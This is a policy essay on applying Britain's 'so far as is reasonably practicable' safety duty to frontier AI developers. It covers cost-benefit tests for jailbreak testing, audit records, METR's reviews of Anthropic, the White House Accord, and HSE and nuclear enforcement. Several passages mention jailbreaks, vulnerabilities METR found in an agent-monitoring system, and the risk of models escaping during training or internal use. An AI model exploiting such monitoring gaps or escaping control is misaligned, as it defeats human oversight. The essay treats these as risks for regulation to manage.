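The result is 0.67 expected deaths. At £2 million per death, the month of testing is worth £1.33 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is 30, which exceeds the regulator's default disproportion factor of 10, so the developer may refuse to do the testing.

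The developer must also consider partial measures. Releasing the model only to vetted customers for the month would cost £30 million and avert 0.6 deaths, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 25. Testing for a single week would cost £5 million, because most of the lost sales would come later in the month, when a rival plans to launch. If a week of testing found half as many jailbreaks as a month, its ratio would be 7.5. The developer therefore has to delay release by a week to test the model.

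| Record | A version that passes | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards considered | Jailbreaks over long conversations, with the testers' memo attached | "Biological misuse" |
| Limits applied | The regulator allows one broad jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack, and testers found none in 4,000 hours | "Risk is within our tolerance" |
| Good practice adopted | Outside experts attacked the model for two weeks, as the code requires, and the filters were running on all six routes to it | "Industry-leading safeguards" |
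| Further measures considered | A month's delay, a month of vetted access and a week's delay | A month's delay |
| Reason and figures | Ratios of 30, 25 and 7.5, with sources | "The benefit did not justify the delay" |
| Accountable person | The chief risk officer signed on 10 March and attached the testers' objection | "Leadership approved", dated 19 March |
| Events that reopen it | Any jailbreak that works on most of a fixed set of questions, or the expiry date of 24 September | "Material changes" |

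A record full of numbers can also fail. The developer could count all £110 million of sales as lost, use the observed rate of 1 in 12 for finding a jailbreak, and take the lowest expert estimate, 1 in 5 million. The ratio would be 33,000. The multiplication would be correct, but the record should still fail because the developer counted postponed sales as lost and ignored four of its five experts without giving a reason.

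### What an auditor can settle

In this example, an auditor can check the process by comparing the signature date with the release date. The testers' emails would show whether the list of measures was complete, and the company's accounts would show whether the £40 million was consistent with what the company told investors. Two competent auditors with the same access should agree on nearly all of this.

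They may not agree on the experts' figure of 1 in 50,000. If the true chance was more than three times higher, the ratio falls below 10 and the developer should have waited the full month. An auditor can check that the developer asked qualified people, kept all their answers and used a cautious one, but not whether that answer was right.

Some of the estimates for the steps leading up to an epidemic can be checked against test results. If the developer repeatedly puts the chance of finding a serious jailbreak at 1 in 3, and longer testing finds one nearly every time, the auditor can require a higher figure. There is no similar way to correct the estimated chance of the epidemic itself.

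A record can fail an audit even when its conclusion is correct. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor would be right to fail that record, because the next model might be more dangerous and the same weak survey would not reveal that.

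Comparing the public and private versions of a developer's report can be just as useful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The two versions could both be accurate, but only readers of the private one would know how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

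### When the developer must do the assessment

The developer should complete the records at four points, because some safeguards become much more expensive or impossible later.

- **Before a large training run.** The developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data and improve the security of the computers that will hold the weights. It has no test results for the new model, so it has to rely on forecasts from smaller ones.
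- **Before internal use.** A model that can write and run code inside the company may be able to escape or interfere with other systems before any customer sees it.
- **Before release.** The developer has the most evidence at this point, and can usually still delay.
- **After a change in ability or an incident.** The developer updates only the records that the change affects.

Internal use is the easiest point to overlook. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without outside regulators being able to see them.

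A regulator would have to define a "large" training run, perhaps by the amount of computation it uses, as California and the EU already do. The regulator should also define precisely what counts as a change in a model's abilities. The developer should rerun a fixed set of tests after each major update and reopen the assessment if a score crosses a stated threshold.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an AI safety law had required a new assessment when a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic and METR would have disagreed about whether one was due. The regulator could avoid some disputes over unclear thresholds by telling developers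 to reassess whenever a threshold falls within the range of reasonable estimates.

An expiry date is a useful backstop and should reflect how fast models are improving. If the pace of progress doubles, a safety margin meant to cover a year of improvement lasts only about six months.

### What outside reviewers have achieved

Nobody appears to have audited a frontier developer against a duty like SFAIRP. The closest examples are METR's reviews, some of which have found specific faults. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR described in March 2026. In October, METR reported more vulnerabilities at OpenAI after a similar exercise with the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to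 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR had deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

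METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

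Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, but without them readers have to trust METR on the central conclusion.

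Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have been one of the most useful parts of the project for an auditor applying SFAIRP, because computing power is a large part of the cost of many safeguards.

METR did secure the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worse terms for a lighter review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or redact anything.

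### The White House Accord and California

More companies are about to hire auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

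The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that by 31 December the companies would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They would also announce a plan for technical controls by then, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board would "aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

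The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, and may be free to set easy standards. The controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which covers escapes and hacking by AI agents but not a person asking a model for help with a pathogen. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding. If it does, it could require the auditors to examine rejected safeguards as well as existing ones.

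California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies ways to verify what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study led by Scott Singer, explains that the state took this approach because acting too early may lock in poor rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

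The Carnegie study concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. If companies had to record the safeguards they turn down, the state would know after a few years what safeguards cost and why companies refuse them, and could use that evidence to write better rules.

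### Who should the auditors be?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic sets sensible conditions for the outside evaluators it invites. They need expertise in testing frontier models, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has started giving METR's staff access similar to its own employees', and is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

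Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no money from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave.

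METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that METR's staff are willing to disagree with the company. But METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An auditor should not have to take that risk, so the regulator could appoint the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and forbid developers from dismissing them.

Personal ties are harder to remove because few people have the right skills. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team that assessed it. That person declined, and METR had a colleague without the conflict review the work. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A law could make auditors wait a year before working for a company they had audited, but this might deter some good candidates from becoming auditors.

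METR is also small, with about 35 staff by Gyges's count, against thousands at Anthropic. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can grow, but one nonprofit could not audit every developer. But the work doesn't all require the same rare experts. An accountant can separate lost sales from postponed ones, and a security engineer can check that the filters are running. That leaves specialists in biology or AI behaviour free to examine the hazards and the risk estimates. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If another auditor can repeat a test, the result depends less on who ran it.

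Deep access creates a security risk, because an auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that METR treated as near misses. Attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and others later tried to reach internal data through part of a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A regulator could reduce the risk by having auditors read the most sensitive files on the developer's own machines.

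An audit can protect confidential information without letting the developer control what others learn. The auditor could give the regulator the complete file and publish a shorter version, and the regulator would settle any dispute over redactions. In the public version, the auditor would list what was missing and state whether the verdict depended on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers can see METR's full report.

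### Would the records reward good writing?

A developer with skilled writers could produce seven persuasive records for a dangerous model, and an AI system can now draft them in minutes. The Nimrod safety case was long and expensive but did not identify the danger that destroyed the aircraft. If auditors only read the records, a careless company could do better than a careful one by having good lawyers write them.

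The best protection is to require auditors to test the model and the company as well as the file. A test prompt will show whether a developer's filters are running, however well the developer describes them. Auditors should also decide what a good file would contain before they read it, as ONR's inspectors do. They should base this on testers' requests, budgets and rivals' safeguards. A page limit would also help, because it leaves less room to hide a weak reason.

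Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the main scientific questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

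This is a strong argument against asking an auditor to certify that the risk from loss of control is low. It is a weaker argument against auditing a developer's decisions to reject safety measures, because a claim such as "we rejected this monitoring system, which would have cost £4 million" is much more precise. An auditor can check the price, the date and the objections from staff even while the science is immature. The published evidence that Cotra wants would then improve estimates of what the monitoring system was worth.

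The records are most vulnerable to a company that discourages its staff from proposing expensive safeguards, because a safeguard that nobody proposes leaves no refusal on file. Auditors could interview testers without their managers present, and the law could let any employee add a measure to the list without permission. The developer could still reject the measure, but would have to give reasons.

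## Enforcement and the duty's record in British industry

An auditor can report that a developer wrongly refused a safeguard, but someone with legal power has to make the developer install it. In most British workplaces, HSE's inspectors have that power.

### Inspections and notices

HSE's inspectors can enter a workplace, examine documents, take samples and require people to answer questions. In its business plan for 2025–26, HSE aimed to carry out 14,000 proactive inspections, meaning visits that do not follow an accident or a complaint.

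An inspector who finds a problem can serve one of two notices. In an improvement notice, the inspector tells the company which law it is breaking and gives it at least 21 days to fix the problem. A prohibition notice stops an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury. It can take effect immediately, and the inspector does not have to show that the company has broken the law. Disobeying either notice is a crime.

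Suppose an AI inspector found that a developer's biological weapons filter was off on one of the six routes to its model. The inspector could issue a prohibition notice closing that route until the filter was running, and customers could keep using the other five.

A company can appeal against an inspector's notice to an employment tribunal. In 2013 an inspector decided that corrosion had made the stairs to a Chevron platform's helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal could take those tests into account. The same approach would suit AI. An inspector could serve a notice based on a worrying test result, and the developer could get it cancelled by producing better evidence.

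The regulator can also refuse permission to companies that need it to operate. For nuclear sites, ONR has an intermediate step between approval and closure, which is to supervise a site more closely. In October 2026 the Hartlepool power station was under "significantly enhanced" attention for safety, according to *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

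### Fines, directors and costs

Serious breaches can lead to prosecution. Fines for breaching the general duties have no upper limit, but since 2016 judges in England and Wales have followed a guideline that ties fines to turnover. For a company with a turnover of £50 million or more that deliberately creates a high likelihood of death, the usual range is £2.6 million to £10 million. Judges can impose larger fines if turnover is far above that threshold.

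The guideline fits catastrophic AI risk badly because fines depend on how likely the harm was as well as how serious. If the likelihood of death was low, the usual range for the same company drops to £500,000 to £2.7 million. A judge can move the offence into a higher category if it exposed many people to the risk, but no category covers a small chance of 100,000 deaths.

A company commits the offence when it exposes people to the risk, even if nobody is hurt. In 2012, gas leaked from Total's Elgin platform in the North Sea for more than seven weeks. The leak injured nobody, but a Scottish court fined the company £1.125 million in 2015. Being able to prosecute before anyone is hurt may be the most valuable feature of the British duty for AI, because the first catastrophe might be so severe that a regulator could not act afterwards.

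Directors and managers can be guilty too if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. They face up to two years in prison, and a court can ban them from running companies. Neglect is easier to prove in a small firm, where the director often gave the order, than in a large one, where a decision may pass through several committees. The signed refusals proposed in the previous section would make it clearer who decided.

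Industry pays for part of this work. When a company materially breaks the law, HSE charges it for inspectors' time, and ONR recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to tie ONR's fees more closely to inspectors' expertise and the complexity of the case, and to let ONR keep surpluses. An AI regulator would need a similarly steady income. If it could charge only when it found a breach, it would have little money for checking careful companies and an incentive to find fault.

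### Has the duty made work safer?

In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Great Britain. HSE's business plan puts the more recent toll at 138 workers a year, a figure that also includes the self-employed. The fall is large, but it is hard to say how much of it the Act caused.

The death rate in factories had already fallen by about three-quarters between the start of the century and the 1960s, under the old prescriptive laws. Britain has also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry, which could lower the average death rate even if no job became safer. Suppose a fifth of workers have dangerous jobs, with ten deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and the rest have jobs with one death per 100,000. The average is 2.8. If half of the dangerous jobs disappear and those workers move to the safer jobs, the average falls to 1.9, a drop of about a third.

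Accident figures also leave out diseases that take decades to develop. HSE estimates that past exposures at work are linked to about 12,000 deaths from lung disease each year, nearly 90 times the number of fatal accidents.

HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* says that Great Britain has some of the lowest rates of work injury and death in Europe. This suggests that a goal-setting duty is at least compatible with good safety. It doesn't show that the duty caused the low rates, because countries also differ in their industries and in how they enforce their laws.

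The evidence that inspections work is stronger. California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces it had not inspected. Their 2012 study found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs. However, the inspectors were enforcing American rules, so the result supports inspection in general rather than SFAIRP in particular.

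Independent reviewers have mostly judged the British system favourably. Löfstedt's 2011 review found that the problems lay less in the regulations than in how people interpreted and applied them. HSE says that recent government reviews have found it "mature, well-run and efficient", although this is the regulator's own account. The most persuasive praise comes from a critic, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), whose complaints are described below. Its interim report acknowledged that nuclear regulation was "generally effective in securing safety".

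Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and no accident on a British offshore installation since then has killed anywhere near as many. That is encouraging, but such disasters are rare under any system. If the industry would have had one every 25 years on average without the new system, it would still have had about a 22% chance of having none in the 38 years since 1988. The Elgin leak also shows that a large gas release remained possible under the new system.

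### The nuclear industry's complaint

Some people in the nuclear industry think the duty has made Britain too cautious. The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton. Its interim report, which drew on more than 100 responses to a call for evidence, described "a culture of risk aversion irrespective of cost". It said some countries build nuclear projects for about half what they cost in Britain, and that regulation may explain a substantial part of the difference.

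Fingleton's final report, published that November, gives several examples. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design, some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The design also gained costly ventilation filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

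The report also explains how reasonable steps can lead to a cautious target. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert of exposure adds a 5% chance of fatal cancer. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, which ONR uses as a benchmark for the public's yearly dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. ONR meant the benchmark to be the point where its inspectors could stop asking questions, but companies and inspectors came to treat it as a target.

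Good practice can become stricter in a similar way. If each new plant's safety features become the standard for the next, requirements rise even when the risk has not.

The Taskforce blamed companies as well as regulators. Many companies found it easier to add another safety measure than to argue that they had done enough. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue that it had done enough to protect a new building against earthquakes, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

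These examples deserve some caution because the Taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies and took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. One of its most striking figures, £700 million to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, resulted from environmental and planning rules rather than SFAIRP.

Companies also sometimes use the gross disproportion test to refuse large measures. Scarr (2026), in *Sizewell C*, quotes a document that rejected raising the new power station's platform from 7.3 to 8.8 metres above sea level as grossly disproportionate. The refusal may have been right, but the cost had been blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

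The complaint still matters for AI, because the feared consequences are also extreme. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* says that the nuclear industry pushes ALARP to its limit because people think a nuclear failure would be severe. An AI regulator could likewise demand too much reduction of a minor risk, such as a chatbot giving bad advice about a ladder, because the company that made it also faces catastrophic risks.

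### Should "gross" go?

The Taskforce recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". The law would list factors to consider, including the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost, and whether a safety measure might prevent "a desirable activity". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) says the recommendation has important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

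For AI, the change would probably weaken the duty. A developer might no longer have to spend $3 million on a filter that prevents $2 million of harm. It could also argue that delaying a useful model prevents a desirable activity, which would make the model's benefits to society a factor in each decision about a safeguard. HSE's rules currently exclude those benefits.

The Taskforce also wanted regulators to presume that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. An AI law should not copy this presumption unless its test of broad acceptability covers societal risk as well as individual risk.

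The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but was more careful about this one in its March 2026 response. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, taking the Taskforce's proposal into account, and to keep the same level of protection for workers and the public. It can keep both promises if, as the Taskforce believes, the measures that companies would stop taking protect almost nobody. If some of those measures do prevent deaths, the government will have to choose between adopting a definition that lets companies drop them and maintaining the current level of protection.

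It planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that there had been significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR expects to publish its revised principles for assessing safety cases in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

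Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks. Regulators could also become too close to the industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) describes a joint reply to the Treasury's call for reform as the first time that industry and regulators had responded to it collectively. The Taskforce itself had said that good regulation needs some tension between regulators and industry.

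The United States may go further, as its nuclear regulator has proposed dropping a 50-year-old rule that requires companies to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a radiation physicist who called the rule "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. A duty to keep reducing risk can lose political support if it isn't clear when companies may stop.

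### The 2025 principles

The UK government's *Ways of Working* principles, published the same month as Fingleton's final report, are meant to fix the problem without changing the law. *Ways of Working* reminds companies and regulators that ALARP does not mean eliminating risk at any cost. It encourages them to use rough estimates where a detailed study would add little, and to agree early on how much evidence is enough.

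The principles also separate two decisions. ONR first judges whether a company has met its duty, counting only that company's own risks and costs. It then decides how to respond, and here it can consider some wider factors, such as the effect on risks at other companies. A company that has not fully complied may therefore still get permission for the next stage of a project.

The regulator would do better to consider the argument about careless rivals when choosing a remedy. If it had good evidence that stopping a developer would increase the total risk, it could record the breach and choose a different remedy, such as extra monitoring.

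### What an AI regulator would need

The regulator would first need staff who could redo a developer's analysis and explain to the developer why the analysis was wrong. ONR employs more than 600 people to oversee 36 licensed nuclear sites, among other duties. There are far fewer frontier developers, but their products change much faster than power stations.

The regulator would have difficulty hiring specialists. The government admits that pay for specialist regulators has not kept up with the skill the work requires, and AI companies can pay more than most nuclear companies. The Environment Agency told ministers that finding enough nuclear experts would be "critical" to the reforms (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). HSE says in its business plan that demand has exceeded its capacity in several areas. A levy on developers could fund higher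 salaries, but Parliament would have to exempt the regulator from normal public sector pay rules.

Britain already has many of the right people at the AI Security Institute. What the Institute lacks is power.

| | HSE | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspectors can enter workplaces and demand documents | Companies give access voluntarily |
| Changes | Can order them with an improvement notice | Can only recommend them |
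| Stopping an activity | Can order it with a prohibition notice | Cannot |
| Prosecution | Can prosecute in England and Wales | Cannot |

One advantage of the Institute's position is that companies may be more open with scientists who can't prosecute them. If Parliament created an AI regulator, as MPs and peers have proposed, the Institute could remain a separate technical body that tests models for it. But the regulator would need to see the results, so companies would probably be less open with the Institute than they are now.

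The power to stop an activity would have to cover training and internal use as well as release. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually pause and resume later, and the main cost is idle chips. A release is also easy to stop before it happens. Afterwards, a notice could still cut off access to a model on the developer's own servers, but not to copies the public had already downloaded.

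Enforcing the duty against companies based abroad is harder. Parliament could apply it to anyone who supplies a model in Britain, much as the EU does for its own market, and require foreign developers to appoint a legally responsible representative here. The regulator could then block British sales. But it could not inspect a data centre in Texas without American help, and courts do not generally collect another country's criminal fines. A developer that sold nothing in Britain would have little to lose by ignoring the regulator, yet its model could still harm people here. Britain would need agreements with the governments of the countries where such developers operate.

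### Would penalties deter a developer?

A company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay a fine for it, just as it can't pay damages in a lawsuit. Penalties for exposing people to risk avoid this problem because they can be imposed before any harm occurs. They also work on a developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible, since the developer is fined for the missing safeguard.

The penalty must also be large enough that leaving out a safeguard doesn't save money. Suppose a safeguard costs £40 million a year, and the developer thinks it has an even chance of getting caught each year without it. A £10 million fine, the top of the usual British range, has an expected cost of only £5 million a year, so leaving out the safeguard is cheaper. The fine would have to exceed £80 million to make the safeguard the cheaper option. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide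 turnover, which would be £600 million for a developer with sales of £20 billion.

A notice avoids most of this arithmetic. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a month without sales cost the developer £40 million, as much as this safeguard costs in a year. If a prohibition notice kept the model off the market until the safeguard was running, the developer would have a strong reason to install it quickly. The size of the company's assets and of the fine would matter only if the company was tempted to disobey.

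An inspector can serve a notice only about a danger that somebody has found. Developers have the best chance to find dangers in their models, but the prospect of a notice gives them a reason to keep quiet. Heavy fines and prison sentences are therefore still useful for companies and managers who hide test results or mislead an inspector.

Even an honest developer may miss a danger, and an AI system could escape during training before any inspector had visited. It would be safer to require developers to get the regulator's permission before starting the largest training runs or releasing a much more capable model for the first time. The nuclear industry's experience suggests limiting this requirement to a few decisions, with published deadlines and a quick way to challenge a refusal. Notices would be enough for routine updates and for models no more capable than those the regulator had already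 approved.
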